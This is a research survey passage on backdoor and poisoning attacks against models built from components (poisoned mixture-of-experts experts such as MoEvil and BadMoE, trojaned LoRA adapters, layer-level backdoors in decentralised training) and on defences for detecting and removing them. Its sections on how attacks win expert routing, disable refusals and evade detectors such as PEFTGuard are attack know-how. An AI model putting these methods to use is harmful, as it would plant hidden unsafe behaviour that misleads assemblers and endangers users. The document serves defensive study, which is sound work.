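Take a layer with four experts, two of which process each token. For one token, the gating network gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. It drops the two lowest scores and applies the softmax function to the others:

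$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.73, \qquad \frac{e^{1}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.27 .$$

The first expert gets 73% of the weight, the second gets 27% and the other two get none. (Some models apply the softmax before dropping the low scores. The two shares are then 64% and 24%, in the same proportion.)

If the bad expert is the one with a score of 0, it has no effect on this token, however harmful its weights are. If its score rises to 1.5, it ranks second and gets 38% of the weight. A modest change in score can therefore give a large influence to an expert that had none.

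A poisoned expert may not change the model's behavior even when it is selected. Suppose that a positive combined output makes the model comply with a harmful request and a negative one makes it refuse. If a clean expert with 73% of the weight produces −1 and a poisoned expert with 27% produces +1, the total is −0.46 and the model refuses. The attacker could strengthen the poisoned expert's output to +3, which raises the total to about +0.08, so the model complies. The attacker could also get the poisoned expert a higher score. If it had 73% of the weight and the clean expert had 27%, an output of +1 would be enough to bring the total to +0.46.

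*BadMoE* states the same limit as an inequality. With the gating decisions held fixed, altering some experts changes a layer's output by

$$\lVert \Delta h \rVert \le m\,\Gamma ,$$

where $m$ is the altered experts' combined share of the weight and $\Gamma$ is the largest change in any one expert's output.

A real model selects experts separately for every token in every layer. Its gating networks usually learn from examples of the experts' advertised tasks, which include no harmful requests, so chance largely determines which experts handle a harmful request. The publisher of an expert cannot check this in advance because the gating networks do not exist when the expert is published.

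### MoEvil: an attacker who only publishes an expert

In *MOEVIL*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) designed an attack to overcome both obstacles. The attacker uploads one fine-tuned model and takes no part in the assembly. The attacker knows that assemblers usually turn feed-forward parts into experts, but not what kind of gating network the assembler will use. All the other experts are safe.

The MoEvil attack trains the expert to strongly prefer harmful answers over refusals, so that the harmful effect survives mixing with other experts. It also makes the expert's internal representation of a harmful answer resemble that of an answer to its advertised task, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. A gating network that has learned to send mathematics to this expert then tends to send it harmful answers too. The attack concentrates on the opening words of the answer, because a model that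 has begun by agreeing will usually continue, even if safe experts handle most of the later tokens.

Kim and colleagues built one mixture from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and another from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each mixture had four experts, one each for mathematics, coding, commonsense reasoning and biomedical questions, and used two per token. In the main tests, they poisoned the fine-tuned mathematics expert. After assembly, they trained the gating networks on 5,000 ordinary examples without changing the experts' weights.

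They measured harmfulness on the AdvBench requests, using Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to judge the answers. For comparison, they tried two simpler attacks. One trained the expert to prefer harmful answers without influencing the gating network, and the other fine-tuned the expert directly on harmful answers.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score, clean expert | 80.8 | 82.5 |
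| Mathematics score, MoEvil expert | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Harmful answers, MoEvil expert alone | 96.5% | 98.3% |
| Harmful answers, mixture of clean experts | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Harmful answers, mixture with preference training only | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Harmful answers, mixture with direct fine-tuning | 51.9% | 35.2% |
| Harmful answers, mixture with MoEvil | 79.4% | 64.0% |

MoEvil raised the Llama mixture's rate of harmful answers from 0.58% to 79.42%, while the expert lost less than one point in mathematics. The Llama mixture performed as well as a clean one across the four tasks. The Qwen mixture did slightly worse, mainly because its coding score fell from 70.1 to 63.4.

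On its own, the preference-trained Llama expert gave harmful answers to 96.7% of the requests, but a mixture that combined it with three safe experts did so for only 0.8%. Direct fine-tuning on harmful answers still made the Llama mixture unsafe about half the time, so Kim and colleagues go too far when they describe existing attacks as ineffective against mixtures.

Measurements of the gating networks support the paper's explanation of how MoEvil works. In 11 of the Llama mixture's 28 layers, the gating networks gave the poisoned expert an average share above a third for the opening tokens of harmful answers. For a single token, a share above a third guarantees a place in the top two, because two other experts cannot both have more. An average above a third doesn't guarantee this for every token, but it does show that the gating networks favoured the poisoned expert in those layers.

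### Poisoning without a trigger

MoEvil needs no trigger, so it is strictly a poisoning attack rather than a backdoor. As with TrojanMerge, a few harmful requests are enough to show that the finished model is unsafe.

The same requests would expose the expert before assembly, because it answers almost all of them when run alone. It therefore counts as a trojaned component only if the assembler tests for skill but not safety. Kim and colleagues reply that many useful fine-tuned models are unsafe for innocent reasons, and that an assembler who rejected them all would give up a lot of skill. An assembler might therefore accept an unsafe expert and expect the safe ones to outweigh it. This sometimes works, as it did with the preference-trained expert, but MoEvil shows that an attacker can make it fail.

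### Where MoEvil works and where it fails

The attack's success depends heavily on which expert the attacker supplies. The Llama mixture gave harmful answers to 90.4% of requests when the coding expert was poisoned, but to only 15.4% with a poisoned reasoning expert and 4.6% with a poisoned biomedical one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the form of the experts' answers explains the difference. The mathematics and coding experts had learned to write explanations, which resemble harmful instructions. The reasoning and biomedical experts had learned to answer with a single letter, so the gating networks rarely selected them for longer text. A variant of the attack that also took the request into account raised the rates for these two experts to 29.4% and 11.2%.

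Adding safe experts weakened the attack gradually. With six experts in the Llama mixture, the rate was still 54.6%. The type of gating network mattered as well, but its effect differed between the two base models:

| Gating network | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts per token, with load balancing | 79.4% | 64.0% |
| Two experts per token, without load balancing | 65.0% | 56.5% |
| One expert per token, drawn at random according to the shares | 32.9% | 85.8% |
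| All four experts, weighted by their shares | 64.0% | 76.9% |

Load balancing during training encourages the gating network to use all the experts. Using one expert per token gave the lowest rate for Llama and the highest for Qwen, so an assembler can't rely on any of these designs for protection.

All these mixtures used small models, and their experts' weights stayed frozen after assembly. Training the whole mixture, as DivMoE does, would also change the poisoned expert and might weaken the attack.

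### Defences tested against MoEvil

Kim and colleagues first tried safety training, which teaches the finished mixture to prefer safe answers. To reduce computation, they trained only the gating networks. This worked well when one of the four experts was poisoned, the case for which they had designed the attack, but largely failed when two or more were.

The number of clean pairs helps explain this. Four experts form six pairs. If one expert is poisoned, three pairs are entirely clean, and the gating network can learn to use those for harmful requests. If two are poisoned, only one clean pair is left. If three are poisoned, every pair contains a poisoned expert.

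Training the experts themselves in a few important layers reduced harmfulness substantially, even with two or three poisoned experts. But this required training 3,512 times as many weights, which removes much of the saving that leads people to assemble a model from existing parts.

For the other defence, Kim and colleagues adapted the attack, preparing the coding expert so that the gating network would send it harmful requests, which it would then refuse. The rate of harmful answers in the Llama mixture fell from 79.4% to 29.8%, with almost no loss of performance. Against direct fine-tuning, it fell from 51.9% to 0.6%. These results are close to a best case, because the defender knew how the attack worked and trained on the same set of harmful requests as the attacker.

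### Attackers who control the whole mixture

An attacker with a finished mixture can study its gating networks and design a backdoor around them. In *BadMoE*, the attacker downloads a model such as Mixtral, alters it and re-uploads it as an improved version. An assembler could also carry out this attack, but someone who publishes only a single expert could not.

The attacker picks experts that are rarely used for the target task and finds a short trigger that the existing gating network sends to them. The attacker then trains those experts, along with the attention parts, to produce the desired output. The gating network stays unchanged.

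In tests on Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time for most combinations of model and task. The main exception was classifying emotions in tweets, where the success rate ranged from 62% to 93%. The poisoned models performed about as well on clean inputs as models that had been harmlessly fine-tuned. Simpler backdoors with fixed triggers often had similar success rates, so the main advantage of *BadMoE*'s routing-based trigger was that it was harder to filter out. On Mixtral, the ONION filter, which deletes words that look out of place, cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 97.5% to 36.5%, while the *BadMoE* trigger still worked 96% of the time.

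Further experiments confirmed that the altered experts were essential. Replacing them with the original versions reduced the number of successes from at least 196 out of 200 to zero in all three models, while replacing the same number of other experts made no difference. But sending ordinary inputs through the altered experts never produced the attacker's output, so the backdoor also depends on how the trigger changes the text's internal representation.

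A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can locate the altered experts by comparing weights. In the *BadMoE* tests, this comparison found both altered experts every time. It didn't reveal whether the changes were malicious, because harmless fine-tuning had changed the weights by about as much.

A defender without a trusted copy can target rarely used experts. Removing them eliminated the backdoor in both models tested, but OLMoE's score for summarising conversations fell from 31.6 to 5.9. A gentler method kept the experts but redirected tokens away from the least used ones. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% on OLMoE and 18% on Mixtral, and OLMoE's summarising score was 22.1.

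*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* presents BadSwitch, an attack in which the attacker controls the training. It finds the experts that react most strongly to poisoned examples and routes triggered inputs only to them. Success rates were 90% to 100% for classification and 53% to 100% for text generation. The attack poisoned half of the training examples, and some models lost much of their normal ability. On a long-answer task, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 59%.

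In the *BadMoE* experiments, an adapted version of BadSwitch with ordinary gating succeeded at most 16% of the time. According to *BadMoE*, the original attack has to control how the model selects experts while it is running. If so, the attacker would have to supply or operate the software that runs the model, not just upload altered weights. The adaptation may also have weakened the attack.

The third attack in this group, *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025), requires less control because the attacker needs to alter only part of an image classifier's training data. The targeted models divide a picture into patches, and several of them discard patches that seem unimportant, so an ordinary trigger may be discarded or split between experts. BadPatches puts the trigger in patches that the model is likely to process, usually those showing the main object. With 0.05% of the training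 images poisoned, it reached a success rate of 96.8%. Pruning did not remove the backdoor unless the defender also fine-tuned the model.

### A contributor who holds only some of the layers

In decentralised post-training, several participants fine-tune one model together, and each may hold only some of its layers. A participant receives intermediate values from the previous group of layers, processes them and passes the results on. Each participant's layers keep changing until training ends, so there is no finished component to download and test.

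In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who controls only some of a model's layers could plant a backdoor. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four groups of four layers and gave the attacker the second group. The attacker saw neither the model's input text nor its output text. The other participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

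The attacker first trains a private copy of the base model to answer harmful requests when a trigger word is present, changing only the layers they will later control. The change to these layers is the backdoor's task vector. During the joint training, the attacker adds this vector to their layers in small portions.

The trigger reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 80% to 6%. The model learned the finance task almost as well as it did without the attack, so the usual measurements of training progress showed little sign of the attack. After a final round of safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added the whole task vector at the start, the safety training erased the backdoor.

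This attacker has an advantage over one who supplies an expert. Every token passes through the attacker's layers, and no other participant's layers process it in parallel, so the router can't skip the backdoor and other outputs can't dilute it. But the attacker must take part throughout training and know the base model. They also need to know which layers they will receive, although Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attacker could prepare a task vector for every possible group of layers.

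The experiment covers one small model, one dataset and one position in the chain, and Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work. Another participant could repeat the attacker's calculations and check whether the weight updates match. Checking every update would roughly double the computation for those layers, but random checks would require less and might catch an attacker who has to alter the weights repeatedly.

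## Detecting a trojaned part before or after assembly

An assembler who downloads finished components can examine each one before combining them, and can examine the whole model afterwards. Detection methods differ mainly in what they require. The methods that need the least computing power read only the numbers in the component's file. Others run the model, which takes more computing power and requires choosing inputs. Some compare the component with its base model to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Many also require a collection of components already known to be clean or trojaned.

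| Method | Runs the model | Compares with base weights | Known examples required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on adapter weights | No | No | Clean and trojaned adapters |
| Statistics of adapter weights | No | No | Clean adapters, sometimes trojaned ones too |
| Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning changed | Yes | Yes | None |
| Trying a list of possible triggers | Yes | No | A few clean adapters |
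| Reconstructing the attacker's output | Yes | No | None |
| Testing each request with a harmful question | Yes | No | None |

Most research on detecting trojans from weights concerns LoRA adapters. An adapter file contains only the change to the base model, so the defender doesn't need to subtract the base weights to isolate it.

### A classifier for adapter weights

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to recognise trojaned adapters from their weights. They first made 13,300 adapters, some clean and some with a known backdoor, and released the collection.

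PEFTGuard multiplies each adapter's factors $B$ and $A$ into full-sized matrices, so that adapters of different ranks have the same shape. It then stacks the matrices from all the layers into one block. For Llama-2-7B, with two attention matrices adapted in each of 32 layers, the block measures 64 × 4096 × 4096 and holds just over a billion numbers. A neural network then condenses the block and labels the adapter clean or backdoored.

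PEFTGuard was 98–100% accurate on adapters for Llama-2-7B when the attacks were of the same kind as those in its training data. Results were similar for six other base models, each with its own classifier. Training on only 100 adapters gave 97% accuracy. An older detector, which classified models by their internal responses to selected queries, was 51% accurate on instruction-following adapters, about the same as guessing.

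A classifier trained only on rank-256 adapters was 96–100% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048. It also worked on three LoRA variants missing from its training data, but its accuracy fell to 50% on a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training.

Unfamiliar attacks were a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in news-classification adapters, trained a classifier on one kind and tested it on the others. Accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. They then trained on three kinds at once, changed the training objective and averaged the weights of three classifiers, which raised accuracy on the fourth kind to 90–95%. A hub that used PEFTGuard would therefore need a broad collection of known attacks. It would also need a new classifier for every base model whose matrices have different dimensions.

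### Simple statistics of the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers. They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it may appear as one unusually strong direction in the weight change. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 of these per matrix. If the singular values are $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, two of the statistics are

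$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \text{where } \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}.$$

$E$ is the strongest direction's share of the total, and the entropy $H$ is low when a few directions dominate. Four equal strengths give $E = 0.25$ and $H \approx 1.39$, while strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give $E = 0.70$ and $H \approx 0.94$. The other statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, and the kurtosis of its entries, which is high when a few are extreme. The detector computes all five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, then uses logistic regression to combine the results into a single score.

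Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters. Each detector then correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new trojaned ones.

The test was narrow, however. Its trojaned adapters had the same two triggers as those used for training, so the perfect score should be compared with PEFTGuard's results on familiar attacks. The main experiments also applied LoRA only to layer 21, whereas adapters often change every layer. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the separation between clean and trojaned adapters was 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9.

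Lelle's study of a poisoned security filter used an even simpler statistic to detect trojaned adapters. It measures how much the size of the change varies across an adapter's 196 matrices, after adjusting for each matrix's dimensions. Poisoning enlarged the feed-forward changes by about 2–3% and the attention changes by 0.4–1.4%, which made the sizes more uneven. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the variation was greater in all 30 trojaned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. But the gap between the two groups was only about a third as wide as the spread among the four clean adapters.

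The two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about which features reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was among the weakest clues and concentration in one direction among the strongest. In Lelle's adapters, statistics based on size worked best, and most measures of concentration were little better than chance. The studies used different base models, layers and tasks, so both results may be correct for the adapters tested, but a defender can't assume that either clue will work elsewhere.

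### Recalibrating for each base model

Lelle repeated the weight test on two other base models. The table gives AUROC scores for telling trojaned adapters from clean ones, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in size between matrices | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Average size, all matrices | 98% | 68% | 100% |
| Average size, feed-forward matrices | 99% | 70% | 100% |
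| Ratio of attention to feed-forward size | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| Clean and trojaned adapters tested | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |

None of the 19 statistics worked well on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best caught 9 of the 19 trojaned adapters when the threshold was set high enough to avoid flagging any of the four clean ones. Weak backdoors don't explain the failure, because three of the adapters had a backdoor that worked 96% of the time and still had the same average variation in size as the clean adapters. The random seed used in training affected this statistic more than the poisoning did, so collecting more clean adapters would not have helped.

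The perfect scores for Llama are weak evidence. With three adapters in each group, a meaningless statistic would separate the two groups perfectly one time in ten, and Lelle examined many statistics.

Thresholds also depend on rank. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed all three trojaned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank. The base model is harder to allow for, because the useful statistic may change along with the threshold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found this too, with a different statistic strongest on each of their three models. A hub could calibrate a detector for its most popular base models, but adapters for obscure ones would go unchecked.

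### Comparing a checkpoint with its base

A defender has to compare a full checkpoint with its base model to see what fine-tuning changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights and extract the strongest directions from the difference, which they found correspond to newly learned behaviours. A defender can then run the model and watch for inputs whose internal representations line up unusually well with one of these directions. The method needs no examples of backdoors and no data resembling the unknown training set.

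The same directions can reveal what a model's developers trained it to do. In commercial chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan found traces of training on mathematics, emoji use and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could also recognise, with up to 95% accuracy, when someone asked a model about a topic its developers had tried to make it forget.

Subtracting the base model's weights to look for a backdoor depends on having the right base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) notes that Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor detection gets worse without the base weights. Uploaders name the base model themselves, and hubs don't verify the claim. If the stated base is wrong, the result mixes the attacker's changes with unrelated differences between the two models.

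### Trying a list of possible triggers

Lelle's second detector runs the adapter. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of prompt injections that the security filter ought to catch, and records how often the filter lets them through. If $r_p$ is the failure rate for phrase $p$ and $\bar r$ is the average over all the phrases, the detector uses two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \bar r, \qquad \text{mean} = \bar r .$$

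A large gap means one phrase works much better than the rest, as happens with a narrow backdoor. A high mean points to a backdoor that many phrases set off. One adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples had a gap of 0.44 and a mean of 0.09. For a clean adapter, both numbers were 0.02 or lower.

Lelle tested the method with the exact trigger, an RFC citation, in the list and without it.

| Phrases in the list | AUROC | Trojaned adapters caught, with no false alarms |
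|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| All except the exact trigger | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| No RFC citations at all | 91–93% | 25 or 26 of 30 |

Removing the trigger made no difference, because the backdoor also responded to other RFC citations. When all RFC citations were removed, the detector missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable. The weight statistic caught all of those adapters, so the two methods together found every trojaned adapter for the smaller Qwen model.

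The phrase test transferred to new base models much better than the weight statistics did. With the original thresholds, it correctly classified one clean and six trojaned adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and one clean and three trojaned adapters for Llama.

The gap worked badly for a different trigger, a long phrase made of common words. When the list contained nothing similar, the gaps for three trojaned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter had a gap of 0.029. The mean clearly identified two of the three trojaned adapters. With a longer list, the clean adapter's gap rose to 0.031, above the original threshold of 0.025, so it would have caused a false alarm. Lelle had set that threshold using only four clean adapters.

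The method is also easier to apply to a filter than to a chatbot. A filter that should answer "injection" can fail in only one important way, so the defender knows which failure to count. A chatbot's backdoor might insert an advertisement, insult the user or write insecure code, and the defender would need a separate test for each.

### Reconstructing the attacker's output

A defender could search for the trigger itself instead of relying on a fixed list. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) explains that this is hard in language models because there are too many possible phrases to try, and because some words push a model towards an answer even without a trojan. "Magnificent" pushes any competent sentiment classifier towards a positive label, so the search has to exclude such words or it will report them as triggers.

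*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a scanner that narrows the search for triggers by using models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks through them for phrases that cause unusual output and attention patterns. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal.

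*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. Training on poisoned examples teaches a model the attacker's text as a fixed sequence, so each word strongly predicts the next even when the trigger is absent. Suppose the text is "Buy Acme shares today". Without the trigger, a backdoored model would almost never begin an answer with "Buy". But if the scanner supplies "Buy" as the first word, the model is likely to continue with "Acme shares today", whatever the question. A clean model's continuation would depend on the question.

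As *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It then looks for a continuation that stays probable across many ordinary prompts. With prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the average probability of the next token $y_t$ is

$$\bar P(y_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x_j, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) .$$

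If this average stays high throughout a sequence, BAIT reports the sequence as the attacker's target. In the tests described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a model counts as backdoored if its score exceeds 0.9. Those tests included backdoors that require two triggers at once. They also included three closed OpenAI models, which the researchers had fine-tuned and could query only through the company's interface.

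*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises the results of BAIT's own evaluation as an average AUROC of 98% across 153 models and six types of attack, compared with about 61% for earlier methods.

BAIT's main weakness is that it assumes the attacker's output is always the same. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), the trigger makes a Llama 2 chat model comply with any harmful request, so every answer is different, and BAIT classified the model as clean. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the input, although it raised no false alarms on that paper's clean models. It missed RogueMerge's backdoor too, even though that backdoor had a fixed output.

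### Testing requests as they arrive

For chat models whose refusals an attacker can switch off, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, developed BEAT. Harmful answers vary with the request, but refusals are much alike, so BEAT looks for changes in refusal. It works while the model is in use:

1. The defender chooses a harmful question, called the probe, that the model refuses consistently, and samples several answers to it.
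2. When a user's request arrives, BEAT attaches it to the probe and samples several answers to the combined text.
3. BEAT compares the meaning of the opening words in the two sets of answers.
4. If they differ by more than a set threshold, BEAT flags the request.

The model's refusal of the probe barely changes when the request is ordinary, or when it is harmful but lacks the trigger. A request containing the trigger stops the model from refusing any part of the input, including the probe. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the attacker's request contains it.

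Yi and colleagues tested BEAT against eight attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and it detected them with an average AUROC above 99.6%. It also recognised common jailbreaks, with an average above 96%. Such jailbreaks work similarly to the attacks, since one piece of text unlocks many different harmful requests.

Yi and colleagues point out that BEAT needs a probe that the model almost always refuses. If the model often answers the probe even without a trigger, a trigger can change its behaviour only slightly, so triggered requests are harder to tell from ordinary ones.

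BEAT also has to generate several extra answers for every request, though only the first few words of each. It cannot detect a backdoor that does not affect refusals, such as one that inserts an advertisement.

### Attackers who prepare for the detector

Most of these results assume that the attacker did not try to avoid detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state this assumption. They expect that an attacker could spread the malicious change over more directions, perhaps making the backdoor less effective, but they did not test this.

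Sun and colleagues tested attackers who try to evade PEFTGuard. In the strongest attack, the attacker trains a copy of the detector on the same data, then makes small changes to the finished adapter until the copy labels it clean. The table shows one of the methods they tried, at three strengths.

| Change to the adapter | Adapters that escaped PEFTGuard | Backdoor success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
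|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Small | 16% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| Large | 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that evading the detector seriously damages the model. With this method, though, the adapter performed its advertised task as well as before, and only the backdoor weakened. Many attackers would accept a 79% success rate in return for a 65% chance of escaping detection. But the results varied widely around these averages, which don't show whether the adapters that escaped were the ones whose backdoors still worked. The attackers also changed the adapter only after training it. Making evasion a training goal, as RogueMerge does with merging, might weaken the backdoor less.

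An attacker can sometimes avoid detection by putting the backdoor in matrices the detector doesn't examine. PEFTGuard and the 20-number detector both examine only attention matrices. LoRATK's most effective method adds a backdoor to the feed-forward matrices of somebody else's adapter. If the merge keeps the original adapter at full strength, its attention matrices don't change, so either detector must give the infected adapter the same score as the clean one. Extending the detectors to feed-forward matrices would close this gap, and Lelle's results suggest that those matrices are the better ones to examine.

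More recent results on adaptive attackers are mixed. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) found that hardened backdoors did not show up in output tests run without the trigger, but still left a faint trace in the models' early layers.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when trojaned components are rare. Suppose a hub hosts 10,000 adapters, 10 of them trojaned, and its detector catches 98% of trojaned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It would flag about 10 trojaned adapters and 200 clean ones.

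| | Trojaned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on the hub | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Adapters flagged | 9.8 | 199.8 | 209.6 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{9.8}{9.8 + 199.8} \approx 4.7\% .$$

The hub would have to investigate about 210 adapters to find 10 trojaned ones, and it couldn't quickly confirm any of them because nobody knows the triggers. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand clean adapters.

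The published tests are far too small to show that a detector is this reliable. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean adapters per base model, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6% would produce no false alarms on 50 clean adapters about one time in 20. At that rate, the hub would get about 600 false alarms. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

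Running a second detector on the 210 flagged adapters can help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 14 adapters would still be flagged, nearly 10 of them trojaned. In practice, the two detectors may well make some of the same mistakes. Both could flag an unusual but harmless adapter, particularly if they analyze the same weights.

False alarms matter less to an assembler than to a hub. Someone who wants three adapters has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one false alarm, and can choose a different adapter if that happens. A hub that removed everything its detector flagged would take down the work of about 200 innocent uploaders.

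### Scanning the finished model

Scanning the assembled model can reveal faults that no component has on its own, as BEAT's results on SMOKE showed. But those tests used requests containing the trigger, which an assembler scanning a new model doesn't have.

The fast weight-based methods are harder to use after assembly. Once an assembler has merged an adapter into the base and discarded the file, there is no separate change to measure. Subtracting the base gives the combined change from all the components, and thresholds calibrated on single adapters no longer apply. The remaining methods run the model and are slower. BAIT, for example, checks every token in the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, and 20 prompts for each, even the first step takes more than 2.5 million predictions. The assembler also has to repeat the scan whenever the components or coefficients change.

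If a scan flags the finished model, the assembler can look for the component responsible by rebuilding the merge several times, leaving out a different component each time, and checking whether the fault disappears. With five components, this takes five merges, which need little compute, and five scans, which may need a lot. If the fault disappears when either of two components is missing, the backdoor probably needs both. But if two components carry the same backdoor independently, removing one at a time may never clear the model.

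Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these detectors on a mixture-of-experts model assembled from separate sources. Such a model should be easier to scan than a merge in one respect, since each expert's feed-forward matrices remain intact and a defender can compare them with the base model's. A detector that examines only attention matrices would be a poor choice, because the usual recipe averages those. BAIT and BEAT could run on a mixture without modification, but the gating network might not route their test inputs to the poisoned expert. Even inputs that reach that expert may not reveal the trojan, since the altered experts in *BadMoE* never produced the attacker's output on ordinary inputs.

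## Removing a backdoor from a merged model

A detector can flag a merged model, but as *Plato's Form* (2026) points out, it cannot make the model safe to use. Repair means changing the model's weights to lower the attack success rate while keeping the useful skills. The assembler usually has to do this without knowing which component is bad or what the trigger is. Without the trigger, the assembler can't measure the attack success rate before or after the repair, which researchers can do only because they planted the backdoor themselves.

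Resetting every weight to its value in the base model removes any backdoor that a component added, but it also removes everything else the components contributed. Better methods try to undo less, so they have to separate the malicious changes from the useful ones, and both often affect the same weights. If fine-tuning moved a weight by +0.0010 for the useful task and by +0.0004 for the backdoor, the model file contains only the total, +0.0014.

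### Resetting suspicious weights

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to remove backdoors from merges of models with different skills. Its method, Defense-Aware Merging, resets selected weights to the base model's values. In principle, it selects them with two masks, one for weights where the components' tasks interfere with each other and one for weights that seem to carry a backdoor. The published implementation uses a single mask for both purposes.

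To find the suspicious weights without knowing the trigger, the method searches for a small change to the input images that disrupts the model's answers as a trigger might. It then looks for the weights most sensitive to this change. It needs images from the components' tasks but no labels.

Yang and colleagues merged six CLIP image classifiers, two of them backdoored. On the two affected tasks, the attack success rate was 70.8% with the most accurate ordinary merging method and 64.5% with theirs. Clean models gave the attacker's label for 33% of triggered images on these tasks, so their method removed only about a sixth of the increase caused by the backdoors. Average accuracy over all six tasks fell from 85.9% to 85.2%. Their method did better when four of the six models were backdoored, lowering the attack success rate on the affected tasks from 44.5% to 34.0%.

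Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask also discards useful weights. In the first test, accuracy at recognising car models fell from 75.0% to 69.3%. Adding clean models reduced the attack success rate more than the mask did. With an extra clean model for each of the two affected tasks and plain averaging, as in the "free lunch" study, the average attack success rate over all six tasks was 29.5%. It was 35.8% with the mask alone and 24.5% with both the mask and the extra models.

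They also tested BadMerging, an attack on image classifiers designed to survive merging. Adding it to the repaired merges raised the average attack success rate across six tasks by about one percentage point or less. This is weak evidence of protection, because the comparison doesn't include an unrepaired merge attacked with BadMerging, and the average can hide a high success rate on one task.

### Switching modules between models

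In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) consider the same situation as the "free lunch" study, in which a defender has several models for one task and trusts none of them. They build a new model by taking some weight matrices from each, instead of averaging the models.

One defense treats a backdoor as a shortcut that runs through several consecutive weight matrices. Two attackers are unlikely to put their shortcuts in exactly the same places, so a model that alternates between matrices from the two compromised models should break both shortcuts. The useful skill is more likely to survive because both models started from the same base.

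A network with two layers and no other operations shows the difference from averaging. If fine-tuning changes the layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, the network computes approximately

$$(W_2+\Delta W_2)(W_1+\Delta W_1) \approx W_2W_1 + W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,W_1 .$$

The last two terms contain the backdoor. An averaged model keeps half of each term from both models. A switched model keeps one whole term from the first model and the other from the second, so neither backdoor is complete. Li and colleagues prove that the outputs of switched models are, on average, at least as far from those of the two backdoored models as the averaged model's outputs are. The proof covers only this simple kind of network, and a greater distance does not guarantee a lower attack success rate.

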